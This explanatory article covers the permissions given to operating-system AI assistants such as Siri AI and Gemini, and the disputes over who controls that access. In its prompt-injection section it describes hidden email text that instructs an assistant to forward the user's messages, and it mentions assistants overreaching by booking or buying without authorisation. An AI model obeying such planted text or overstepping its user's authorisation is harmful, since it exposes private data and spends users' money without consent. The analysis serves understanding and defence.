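# Default permissions for AI assistants built into operating systems, and who holds power through them

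## What is an operating-system assistant, and what does a permission give it?

An operating-system assistant is an AI assistant that can read from or act in other apps through access the operating system provides. Examples include Siri on Apple's devices and Gemini on Android phones. An assistant from another company also counts if the device's owner gives it enough access, as some Mac owners have done with ChatGPT.

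Early voice assistants mostly set timers, placed calls and answered questions, but newer ones work across apps. In June Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a version of Siri that can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and carry out actions in apps. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that a presenter at the launch asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Without the presenter touching an app, Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, suggested dishes from the two countries, found a mention of coconut cookies in old messages, drafted an invitation and prepared to send it to a group chat.

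An assistant's abilities depend on its permissions. A permission is a right to read certain data or perform certain actions, and the operating system enforces it. A default is the setting that applies when nobody has made a choice.

### One request and the access it needs

Suppose a user tells the assistant, "Move Thursday's dinner with Lisa to Friday, tell her, and pay the restaurant's new $40 deposit." The assistant has to do more than the three small errands a person would hear in this request.

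| Step | Where | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dinner and check that Friday is free | Calendar | Read |
| Find the restaurant and the booking reference | Email or booking app | Read |
| See whether there is a table on Friday, and on what terms | Booking app or website | Read |
| Move the booking | Booking app | Change |
| Move the calendar entry | Calendar | Change |
| Work out which Lisa, and where she and the user normally talk | Contacts, messages | Read |
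| Tell her | Messaging app | Send |
| Pay the $40 | Booking app, saved card | Pay |
| Confirm the payment, if the bank texts a code | Text messages or notifications | Read |

In five of the nine steps, the assistant only reads information. In the other four it acts, meaning that it changes something outside itself, and some of these changes are easier to undo than others. The user can move a calendar entry back to Thursday, but Lisa will already have seen the message, and the restaurant may keep the deposit. Reading is less visible, but it can also do lasting harm, because nobody can take back private information once a stranger has it. What the assistant reads also affects what it does. If it picks the wrong Lisa from the contacts, it will send the message to the wrong person.

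### The sandbox and its openings

An ordinary app needs little of this. The restaurant's booking app keeps its own list of reservations and doesn't need the user's email. The operating system limits the app's access with a sandbox, a barrier that keeps an app from reading or changing what belongs to other apps. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, much as a shared computer keeps two people's accounts separate. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then blocks an app that tries to read another app's data without the right to do so.

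An assistant can help with the dinner only to the extent that it gets past these barriers. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, objects to letting it do so. She told Nolan (2025), in *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*, that an agent would need a user's Signal contacts and messages, and that this access would give attackers a way in. TechCentral.ie reported a similar example from her, in which an agent finds a concert, buys tickets and messages friends. It would need access to the browser, card details, calendar, contacts and Signal, which she likened to "root access", an administrator's unrestricted control over a computer. The comparison is fair about how much of a person's life one program would see, but it overstates the program's control, because the operating system can still refuse an assistant any one of those rights,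 and a root user could override the refusal.

Permissions let an app reach outside its sandbox, and the user does not control all of them. Google's *Permissions on Android* sorts them into types. Android grants the mildest automatically when the user installs an app. For access to contacts or location, the app has to trigger an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses a single access or action. The user turns on a few powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps, on a separate settings page.

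Only the operating-system vendor, the device maker or software they approve can hold a privileged permission, whatever the user wants. One example on Android is the permission to run functions inside other apps. According to Google's *Manifest.permission*, Android currently grants it only to privileged system apps and to apps whose signing certificates appear on an approved list. A user who trusts a small developer's assistant more than Gemini cannot give that assistant this permission from the settings menu.

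Permissions also differ in how long they last. A standing permission applies to later tasks until someone withdraws it. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists three settings for Gemini's operation of other apps: "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". A user who picks "Always allow" while arranging dinner also agrees to what Gemini does under that permission next month.

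Approval prompts vary just as much in what they cover. "Allow access to Messages?" covers a whole store of data, and the user agrees before seeing anything the assistant will write. "Send Lisa 'Can we do Friday instead?'" covers a single message, which the user can read before approving it. Google says that Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and the last step of a transaction, and that it aims to ask before it sends a message or changes a delivery address. In the dinner example, the user would therefore probably press the button that pays the $40. These statements describe intended behaviour, whereas a permission is firmer because the operating system refuses access that hasn't been granted, whatever the assistant has concluded.

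### Three routes into other apps

The assistant can reach the calendar, the booking and the conversation with Lisa through stored data, functions that apps declare, or the screen. Each route needs different people to cooperate.

Siri would find the restaurant's confirmation email through stored or indexed data. Siri AI draws on the index behind Spotlight, Apple's search tool. Mail, Messages and Photos are Apple's own apps, so nobody outside the company has to agree to their inclusion. Apple explains that other apps are included only when their developers integrate them with Spotlight, so Siri's index search would miss a reservation in a booking app whose developer had not done so. The index may hold years of material, most of it unrelated to Thursday.

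A program can also read stored data directly, without an index of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search conversations in the Messages app on a Mac. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the user must approve several macOS permissions, including Full Disk Access, and that the plugin uses existing features of the Mac, with no new interface from Apple. So OpenAI did not need cooperation from Apple's Messages team or from Lisa. Her half of the conversation becomes searchable when the user installs the plugin, and nobody notifies her.

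Paul Walsh, a security specialist whom Sataua interviewed, compared this to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought the word a little too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on. That is a good answer for the user, but it doesn't address Lisa's position. The Freedom of the Press Foundation makes the better point that her friend could always have taken screenshots and stored them anywhere. Still, a screenshot captures one exchange that somebody chose to copy, while the plugin can search all of them.

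A declared app function is an action that an app's developer has chosen to offer to assistants, such as "send message". Apple's system, App Intents, and Android's, AppFunctions, both require the developer's cooperation. MacRumors notes that Siri's app actions on the iPhone work in Apple's apps and in third-party apps that have added support. On Android, according to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the developer marks a function in the app's code, a software tool lists it in a file, Android indexes the file, and the assistant selects the function and fills in the details. For instance, a calendar's "create event" function takes a title and a start time and returns the new event.

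The assistant sees only what the app's function returns. The restaurant could offer "change booking" as a function but handle deposits only in its own app. How much the assistant learns depends on the function's design. Google's sample email function accepts a search term or a contact's name and returns every match, so a search for "Lisa" would return far more than the emails about the dinner. Developers can disable a function, but they have little means of favouring one assistant over another. In newer versions of Android, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the system leaves the calling assistant's name blank.

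Screen automation means operating an app by reading its screen and simulating taps and typing. It needs no work from the app's developer. When Google introduced its version in February 2026, it promised developers that assistants could use their apps with "zero code" on their part. Screen automation still needs the cooperation of the user and the operating-system vendor. Google started with selected apps for food delivery, groceries and rides, which left out table reservations.

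An assistant that operates an app through its screen sees whatever the app displays while it works. While moving a dinner reservation, it might see old bookings, a phone number and the last digits of a card. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) describes running the app in a virtual window, from which Gemini cannot reach the rest of the phone. Google's permission for screen automation lets Gemini both see and operate the screen, but these powers can be separated. Siri's screen awareness, for example, lets it answer questions about what the user is looking at without tapping anything.

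### On the device or on a server

An assistant's permission to read something is separate from where the reading takes place. Apple says the Spotlight index works entirely on the device, and that some of Siri's models run there too while others run on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. It promises that these servers do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. With Gemini's screen automation, the booking app runs on the phone, but Google processes what appears in the virtual window in the cloud, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders*. The contents of the bookings page would therefore leave the phone.

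An assistant can store data in one place and process it in another. OpenAI told Sataua that the desktop version of ChatGPT keeps conversations on the user's computer by default, and that text from Messages goes into cloud storage only if the user chooses to keep the conversation there. Storing a conversation on the Mac doesn't mean that the model ran there. An assistant that relies on a cloud provider typically has to let the provider's systems read the data to process it, a point the Freedom of the Press Foundation credits to Whittaker. A user would need to check whether "local" in a settings menu refers to storage or processing.

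### A narrow name and a broad effect

A permission can give a program more access than its name suggests. A program with "notification access", for example, receives the message text that every app puts in its notifications, not just an alert that something has arrived.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. Its entry *Access Notifications* (2019) records malicious Android apps that used the notification-access permission to collect one-time login codes and messages from WhatsApp, Telegram and Threema. An app with this permission can also dismiss a notification before the user notices it and press the buttons inside it. The SharkBot malware used the direct-reply feature. According to Google's *NotificationListenerService*, an app with the permission receives all types of notification unless its developer or the user has restricted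 them.

In the dinner example, an assistant with only notification access could therefore read Lisa's answer, reply to it, read the bank's code for the $40 and clear the bank's alert off the screen. The user would not have granted any permission with "messages" or "payments" in its name. End-to-end encryption would not prevent this, because it protects a message in transit and the phone has to decrypt it for display. However, the assistant would see only what each app puts in its notifications, and the permission would not give it access to old conversations.

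Google has since narrowed the permission. Android 15 stopped untrusted apps from reading notifications that contain one-time codes, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2025). The restriction depends on somebody's judgement of which apps to trust. The same access can also be on by default. On Android systems for cars, a manufacturer can name an app in the system configuration, and that app then receives all incoming notifications until the user switches it off, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Notification access and notification listener policy*.

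### Prompt injection, overreach and least privilege

Prompt injection happens when an assistant treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Suppose the email about the new deposit contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI assistant to forward the user's recent messages to a certain address. The user sees an ordinary email, but the assistant's model receives the email and the user's request in one stream of text, as Scientific American explains, and may act on both. This is dangerous when an assistant combines private data, untrusted content and a means of sending information out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The dinner request has all three, since it involves Lisa's messages, the restaurant's email and the power to send a text. Permissions alone do not stop such an attack, because the operating system checks whether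 the assistant may read and send messages, and the user has already agreed that it may.

Overreach is an assistant doing more than its user authorised, with no attacker involved. If the restaurant is full on Friday and the assistant books a different one with an $80 deposit, it has overreached, even if the booking was meant to help. Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, order the wrong quantity or complete a purchase without permission, and tells users they are responsible for the results.

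Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the rights its present task needs. It limits the damage from both problems, since an assistant cannot misuse access it does not have. For the dinner, the assistant would get access to two days of the calendar, one conversation, one booking and a single payment of no more than $40, and every right would end once Lisa has her message and the restaurant has its deposit. Google similarly advises developers to request as few permissions as possible, as late as possible, and says it restricts Gemini's screen automation to the apps and actions relevant to the task. The permissions themselves are broader than such a task needs. Android's permission to read text messages, for example, covers every conversation on the phone and cannot be limited to Lisa's.

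## Who decides what the assistant may touch?

A user who asks an assistant to reschedule a dinner reservation can grant only some of the permissions it needs. The operating-system vendor has already decided which permissions exist, and the developer of the booking app has decided what to offer. If the phone belongs to an employer, an administrator may have disabled something. Regulators and courts can overrule all of them, though usually long after the product has shipped.

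| Decider | What it can grant | What it can veto | Can it change the rule later without asking the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system vendor | Any permission, including privileged ones, and whatever is on by default | Access for any assistant, even one the user prefers | Yes, with a software update, unless the law forbids it |
| Device maker | Privileged permissions for software it builds into its own devices | Features it leaves off those devices | Yes, on its own devices, within its agreements with the vendor |
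| App developer | Declared app functions and entries in the search index | Those same functions, some screen capture, and service to a device or account | Yes, for its own app, but the vendor decides which blocking tools exist |
| Administrator | Features and apps on the devices it manages | The same features and apps | Yes, but only with the switches the vendor supplies |
| User | Ordinary permissions and answers to approval prompts | Any access that has an off switch | Yes, for existing settings; the user cannot add a missing one |
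| Regulator | Access for rival assistants, by an order to the vendor | Practices that break the law | Only through a legal procedure, and courts can review the result |
| Court | Relief from another party's block or ban | Access, by an injunction | No; it needs a case, and a higher court can reverse it |

On an iPhone, Apple fills the first two rows. On Android, the phone's manufacturer can also give a partner's assistant deeper access than any app from the store can get.

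The controls a vendor provides limit what administrators can choose. On Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple's AI features only when they run on the device. A product manager answered that Apple provides no such setting, but that organisations can turn off individual features that may use Apple's servers or an outside AI provider. A hospital that accepts only on-device processing would have to go through the features one by one.

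Before Apple announced Siri AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reviewed the settings for Gemini and Apple's AI features. It found switches for individual apps in Gemini and a way to stop Siri from sending messages through a particular app, but neither system had a simple setting that let users keep the built-in AI out of an app altogether. The EFF asked both companies to add one, like the existing permission for location. Regulators can also change what a vendor must offer, as the EU did with its Android decision on access for rival assistants.

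### Power when nobody objects

De facto power means deciding what happens when nobody objects. If neither the user nor the restaurant has ever opened a settings page about assistants, the vendor's default setting determines whether the assistant can read the confirmation email. Either might be able to object, but only after learning about the access and finding the setting, and many people never change a default.

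The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar gap inside companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss learns which project is best with probability E, and a subordinate learns it with probability e. The boss chooses if she is informed. Otherwise she accepts an informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough, because picking blindly could end badly. The subordinate therefore chooses with probability (1 − E) × e.

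In the dinner example, the user is the boss and the assistant is the employee. The assistant compares the available tables on every request. If the user does so on only one request in ten, the assistant in effect chooses the table the other nine times, even though the user presses "Confirm" on every booking. Someone who delegates thirty errands a day will probably check an even smaller share of them. The comparison with an employee is imperfect because the company that built the assistant largely determines how it ranks tables, so the company also holds some of the real authority.

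Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover every event, and that the owner of an asset holds the residual control rights, meaning the rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle. Suppose the user picked "Always allow" in March, when the assistant could only look up and move reservations, and an update in June lets it pay deposits as well. Nobody settled in March whether the permission would cover payments. The vendor writes the update, so the vendor decides whether to ask again. The user owns the phone but doesn't control its software, and can only react by withdrawing the permission or buying a different phone.

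### How app developers refuse

An app developer can limit an assistant's access by not integrating with it. EFF notes that WhatsApp lets users link it to Gemini and send messages that way, while Signal has no such integration. But Gemini can still reach Signal messages if the user grants it access to notifications.

In May 2025 Signal went further on Windows by blocking Recall, a Microsoft feature that saves regular snapshots of the screen so that the user can search them later. Windows lets an app mark its window as protected, which makes any capture of that window come out blank. Video services use this function to prevent copying, and Signal turned it on by default in its Windows 11 app. The block also stops the user's own screenshots and can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers, so Signal included a switch to turn it off. Signal complained that it had to use a copy-protection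 feature because Microsoft had given developers no proper tool for blocking Recall.

WhatsApp introduced Advanced Chat Privacy in April 2025. The setting applies to a single conversation and stops the people in it from exporting the chat, saving its media automatically or using its messages for AI features. Lisa, who is not in the table of deciders, could use it to get some say over her half of the conversation. But she would have to turn it on, and it governs only features inside WhatsApp, so an assistant could still read her messages through notifications.

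### The Doubao phone

In China, a device maker and its customers agreed to an assistant that some app makers did not want. ZTE, a Chinese electronics company, launched the Nubia M153 phone on 1 December 2025 with an assistant from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The assistant is called Doubao, after ByteDance's chatbot. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) reports that ZTE gave it INJECT_EVENTS, a privileged permission that phone makers normally reserve for their own system components.

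With that permission, the assistant could operate other apps through screen automation without their developers' agreement. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) cites an industry expert who says the phone sends an image of the screen to the cloud for processing at each step, but that the image is not stored there.

Within days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. Two large banks' apps displayed warnings asking customers to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied taking any specific action and said existing security controls might have responded. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) reported that the blocks spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and the game Honor of Kings.

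None of these companies could revoke the assistant's INJECT_EVENTS permission, but they could refuse to serve a phone that used it, and a phone without WeChat is hard to sell in China. ByteDance stopped Doubao from operating WeChat, then limited what it could do in financial apps and games.

ByteDance reasonably argued that the permission was legitimate, that users had to authorise its use, and that the assistant left payments and identity checks to them. The banks also had a real problem, because they could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to catch. Other observers saw a fight over customers. Sacks quotes Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, who said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Taobao had a commercial reason to object, whatever it thought about security, because ByteDance runs a competing shopping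 business.

Sacks's contacts in Beijing told her soon after the launch that regulators were watching how the phone was used before deciding how to intervene. Industry bodies moved sooner. On launch day, a cloud-computing standards committee published guidelines barring agents, the usual word in these disputes for assistants that act, from imitating the user to get past an app's verification. Lv and colleagues reported that dual authorisation, which would require permission from both the user and the app, would take longer.

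ByteDance meanwhile negotiated, and in January TechNode's *ByteDance to launch second-generation Doubao phone in Q2, sources say* (2026) reported that it had gained partial access to ride-hailing, food-delivery and ticketing services. By April it also had partial agreements with Alibaba's platforms, according to TechNode's *Doubao 2 AI smartphone tipped for Q2 debut* (2026), but an agreement with WeChat remained doubtful.

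The second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 with a different rule. DoNews' *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (2026) describes a protocol that lets developers declare whether an assistant may operate their apps by screen automation. During an initial 30-day notice period, Doubao would in principle operate only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and outside apps whose developers had expressly agreed. Sensitive actions such as payments require a fingerprint. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) adds that ByteDance offers phone operation only as a beta.

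Developers thus gained a veto they had lacked with the first phone, a change DoNews attributes directly to the earlier blocks. During the notice period, a developer's failure to reply counted as refusal. If the protocol later treats it as consent, ByteDance, whose own apps were included from the start, will regain much of the de facto power.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the United States, a similar dispute went to court over Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can shop for the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the assistant works. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page, and the assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press, and the assistant carries them out in the browser.

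Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that Perplexity declined to have the browser identify the assistant through a line of text called a "user-agent string", because Amazon could then have blocked it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

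On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that gathered people's Facebook data with their permission. The appeals court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. By the same reasoning, Amazon's objection outweighed the customer's consent.

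The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, cancelled the order on 4 August. Its three judges found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They also decided that the user entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, rather than Perplexity entering them by using the assistant as a tool. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal law could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

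This is a narrow victory for users. The judges held that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon in the sense of the two laws. They did not hold that a customer's permission overrides a shop's refusal, and they left other claims open. In a footnote they wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. An assistant that operates an app on the user's own phone looks much like Comet, but one that opens Amazon's website from its maker's data centre would have a weaker argument.

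Amazon asked the full appeals court on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then changed its approach. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Contract law suits Amazon better because its customers have accepted conditions that it wrote, and because a contract claim does not depend on who "accessed" a computer.

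Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the previous evening. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Customers might share the concern about login details, but the one about personalisation is mostly Amazon's own. For now, Muse users who try to shop on Amazon still get a pop-up refusing entry, even though they can cite a favourable appeals ruling.

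### Agents for platforms and agents for users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) begin by asking who controls the agent. They define "platform agents" as those controlled by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or by firms trying to replace them. They argue that such agents will probably deepen surveillance, make it harder to leave a service and entrench the companies behind them. In the dinner example, a platform agent might suggest the restaurant that pays the agent's maker a commission.

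"Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" argues for agents that users control and that protect their freedom to choose, instead of agents controlled by platforms. This would require public access to computing power and capable models that the platforms do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Siri and Gemini are clearly platform agents under this definition. Comet is harder to classify because it runs on the user's machine but takes its instructions from a company that hopes to displace the incumbents. Even an agent that the user fully controlled would still need access. Android's approved list could prevent it from running functions inside other apps, and Amazon could block it as it blocked Muse. The proposal for open standards therefore matters at least as much as who owns the model.

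Signal wants operating-system vendors to block assistants from an app unless its developer has opted in. It has promised its users private conversations, and it cannot keep that promise if the operating system passes decrypted messages to an assistant. A user's consent doesn't fully solve this problem, because it doesn't cover the other person's messages.

But a veto that protects Lisa can also block what the user wants. A blind user may rely on an assistant to read messages aloud, and a shopper may want help comparing prices because the shop would rather show advertisements. The appeals judges gave weight to such interests when they wrote that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties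 Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. EFF and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also supported Perplexity, in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

EFF's position is consistent with its request for a switch to keep assistants out of individual apps, because both let the user decide. Letting the user decide works well for a shopping list, which concerns nobody else. The case for letting developers block the assistant is stronger when someone other than the user bears the harm, such as a friend whose messages are read or a bank that covers fraud losses. Signal's block on Windows is a compromise. Signal turns it on by default and the user can turn it off, though a friend messaging the user has no way of knowing whether they have.

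## What can assistants reach on iPhones and Android phones?

On an iPhone, the user decides whether to turn on Siri AI and can then exclude individual apps from it. On Android, some controls are in Gemini's settings and others are in the system settings, and Android users cannot grant the most powerful permissions. On both systems, an assistant the user installs gets less access than the one that came with the phone.

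### How Siri AI handles a request

Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, Siri AI works on the iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max, and iPhone 16 models and later. Apple does not offer Siri AI on iPhones in the EU or mainland China.

Apple's "system orchestrator" coordinates the work. Scientific American describes it as a layer that manages the flow of data among Spotlight's semantic index, on-screen content, and the tools that carry out actions inside apps.

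A semantic index finds material by meaning as well as wording. One of MacRumors' sample questions is "What was that movie my brother told me to watch last week?" To answer it, Siri has to identify the brother and recognise a recommendation in a message that may never use the word "movie".

If the user asks to move Thursday's dinner, Siri can look in the index for the restaurant's email and the calendar entry. If the confirmation is open, the user can say "move this to Friday" and Siri can take the details from the screen. Siri can change the booking only if the booking app's developer has provided an App Intent for it.

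Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that a Siri AI request may stay on the phone or go to Private Cloud Compute. If it goes to Private Cloud Compute, the servers analyse it to decide whether the phone can answer by itself or whether Siri should search the web or needs information from the user's apps. A request can therefore go to a server even when the answer is in the phone's calendar.

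The screen doesn't show which route a request took, as the anoni.net community's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026) points out. Users can check by turning on the Apple Intelligence Report in the privacy settings and exporting a file that, according to Apple, lists the requests sent to Private Cloud Compute.

Apple promises not to keep data that Private Cloud Compute processes, but that promise doesn't cover web searches. If a user asks Siri whether a restaurant has a garden, Apple may store the query and use it to improve its search service. The user can stop this by turning off "Help Apple Improve Search". Apple's *Search & Privacy* says that the information Apple receives carries a random identifier, which changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account, and that it excludes search results showing files or content on the phone.

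Siri may send Apple other details, including contact names, relationships such as "my dad" and the names of installed apps. Apple says it uses these only to judge whether Siri understood a request and to help the user's devices recognise what the user says. Apple may keep less revealing records, such as the type of request and whether it succeeded, for up to two years.

Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that Apple's openness at least helps outsiders test its claims. Press reports said that Apple's largest model came from a version of Google's Gemini and that some of the processing might run in Google's data centres. As of June, Apple had not opened that arrangement to the inspection it invites for Private Cloud Compute.

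### Is Siri AI on by default?

Siri AI is off by default, although early reports suggested otherwise. In June, *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (2026) collected complaints that the first test version of iOS 27 no longer had a switch for Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features. The post objected that users once had to turn these features on and now apparently could not turn them off.

Siri AI is one part of Apple Intelligence and has its own switch in the released system. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* tells users to turn on Siri and then, if they want the new version, to tap "Try Siri AI (Beta)". They can switch back by choosing "Use Siri Classic". According to Apple's privacy page, without Siri AI, spoken and typed requests to Siri do not go to Private Cloud Compute.

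The complaint about Apple Intelligence as a whole may still be justified. In October the same blog described a third-party tool that removes Apple's AI models from a Mac and stops the system from downloading them again, which suggests some users couldn't find a suitable setting.

The iPhone prompts users about Siri AI after the update to iOS 27, so they don't have to find it in the settings, according to Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*. This gives users a real choice, but they may know little at that point about what the assistant will read.

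Turning on Siri AI also changes ordinary searches, because Siri and Spotlight then share one interface (Klosowski, 2026, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, EFF). A user who pulls down on the screen to find an app or a contact then invokes Siri too.

If a user declines Siri AI, a feature called Siri Suggestions still learns from their emails, messages, images, notifications, contacts and browsing history so that it can suggest, for example, whom to send a photo to. Apple says that this learning happens on the device and that it does not store the suggestions on its servers. Users can turn the feature off in a separate part of the Siri settings.

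### What the user can exclude

Once Siri AI is on, by default Siri can search emails, text messages, files, photos, notes and more, and the user has to exclude any app they want to keep private.

At launch, excluding an app from Siri was difficult. Users could turn off "Show Content in Search" for one app at a time, but neither they nor developers could stop Siri from answering questions about what an app showed on the screen. Klosowski reported in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (2026) that EFF had found the original controls confusing.

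On 26 October Apple released iOS 27.2, which added a list called "Excluded Apps" to the Siri settings. This is the simple control that EFF had asked for. When a user adds an app, Apple says, Siri stops:

- using information from the app to personalise its answers
- taking actions in the app
- using the app's data to make suggestions elsewhere.

EFF found that questions about the screen also stop working. If Signal is on the list, the user can't ask Siri to pick out an address from a Signal conversation. Siri can't read texts aloud or reply to them if Messages is on the list. The anoni.net community infers that an excluded app's content also stays out of any request sent to Apple's servers, since Siri cannot read it.

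Excluded Apps covers whole apps, so a user cannot stop Siri from reading an app's content and still let it act there. A user might reasonably want Siri to send texts without searching old ones. For example, if a user excludes Messages because Lisa writes about her health there, Siri cannot search those messages, but it also cannot text Lisa that dinner has moved. In *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asked about finer controls that would keep a single sensitive item or field out of the index.

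The user cannot control Lisa's phone either, so her Siri can still read their conversation if she has not excluded Messages on her iPhone.

iOS 27.2 also gave Siri AI more to read. Apple's release notes, as the anoni.net community summarises them, list photos attached to messages, the names of people invited to calendar events, voicemails, Safari's browsing history and its Reading List. Siri can also recall earlier conversations with the user.

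Some of this access is useful. The guest list in Thursday's calendar entry, for example, would help Siri find the right Lisa. But a user who accepted Siri AI in September agreed to a narrower service. The wider access applies by default, although they can exclude an app after reading the release notes. On 1 December, more than a month after the exclusion list was released, Evans (2026) was still introducing readers to it in *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri*.

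### When Siri has to ask

Before an App Intents action that it considers risky, the system can require the user to confirm the action or unlock the phone, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an exchange on Apple's developer forum. The system assesses the risk at the time of each request, and developers can also require these checks in particular situations.

In the dinner example, Siri could look up the opening hours without asking the user but stop to ask before cancelling the booking. If the user declines, the action does not run, according to *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, a blog post about an Apple training session.

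The unlocking rule exists because Siri also works on a locked phone. Without the rule, a thief could ask the phone to read out a booking or send a message. Apple sets a default for each common type of action, based on how sensitive it is. Developers can make the default stricter, but trying to weaken it causes an error when they build the app.

Apple sets a minimum that a careless developer cannot remove. It also decides how its risk assessment works, so two actions that seem equally serious to the user may not produce the same prompt.

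### One AppFunctions call, step by step

AppFunctions, Android's equivalent of App Intents, works on devices with Android 16 or later. Suppose the booking app's developer wants to let assistants move a reservation. Google's overview and technical reference describe the following process.

1. The developer writes a function, which might be called "changeBooking", and marks it as available to assistants. It takes a booking reference and a new date.
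2. A software library produces a file that describes the function. The file gives its name, the information it needs, what it returns and whether it starts out enabled.
3. Android reads the file and adds the function to an index.
4. An assistant that holds the permission EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS searches the index and finds "changeBooking".
5. The assistant checks whether the function is available now. The app may have disabled it temporarily, or may offer it only while a certain screen is open.
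6. The assistant fills in the reference and Friday's date and asks Android to run the function. Android wakes the booking app if necessary.
7. The booking app's own code makes the change and returns either a result or an error.

The developer keeps considerable control in the last step. If the restaurant is full, the app can reject the booking, just as it would if a customer tapped the same date by hand. The assistant also doesn't have to look through the app's screens, where it might see other bookings.

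Android's EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission lets the assistant discover and run functions across apps, so the same permission covers moving a dinner reservation, creating a playlist and sending a message. Only privileged system apps and apps on Android's approved list can hold it, and the booking app's developer does not choose which apps those are.

In May 2026, Gemini's use of AppFunctions was still in a private preview with selected testers. Any developer could declare functions and try them with a sample assistant, but Google allowed only a limited number of apps and system assistants to use the whole process. A booking app could therefore declare its functions correctly without Gemini being able to use them.

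### Gemini's screen automation

Gemini can also operate some apps without declared functions, by running them in the virtual window described earlier.

Google's *Android's Agentic Future* set out rules for this and the other features Google calls Gemini Intelligence. Some rules described how the features already worked, while others were promises.

| Rule or feature | What Google said about it |
|---|---|
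| Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to | Current rule |
| It can enter only the apps that the user allows | Current rule |
| It asks for confirmation before a purchase | Current design |
| It helps to fill in forms through Autofill only if the user opts in | Current rule |
| The user can watch the task, and a notice stays on screen while it runs | Current feature |
| The user can turn automation on for specific apps in the settings | Promised for later in 2026 |
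| Android lists which assistants were active and which apps they used | Promised "soon" |
| Android adds new safeguards against prompt injection | In development |

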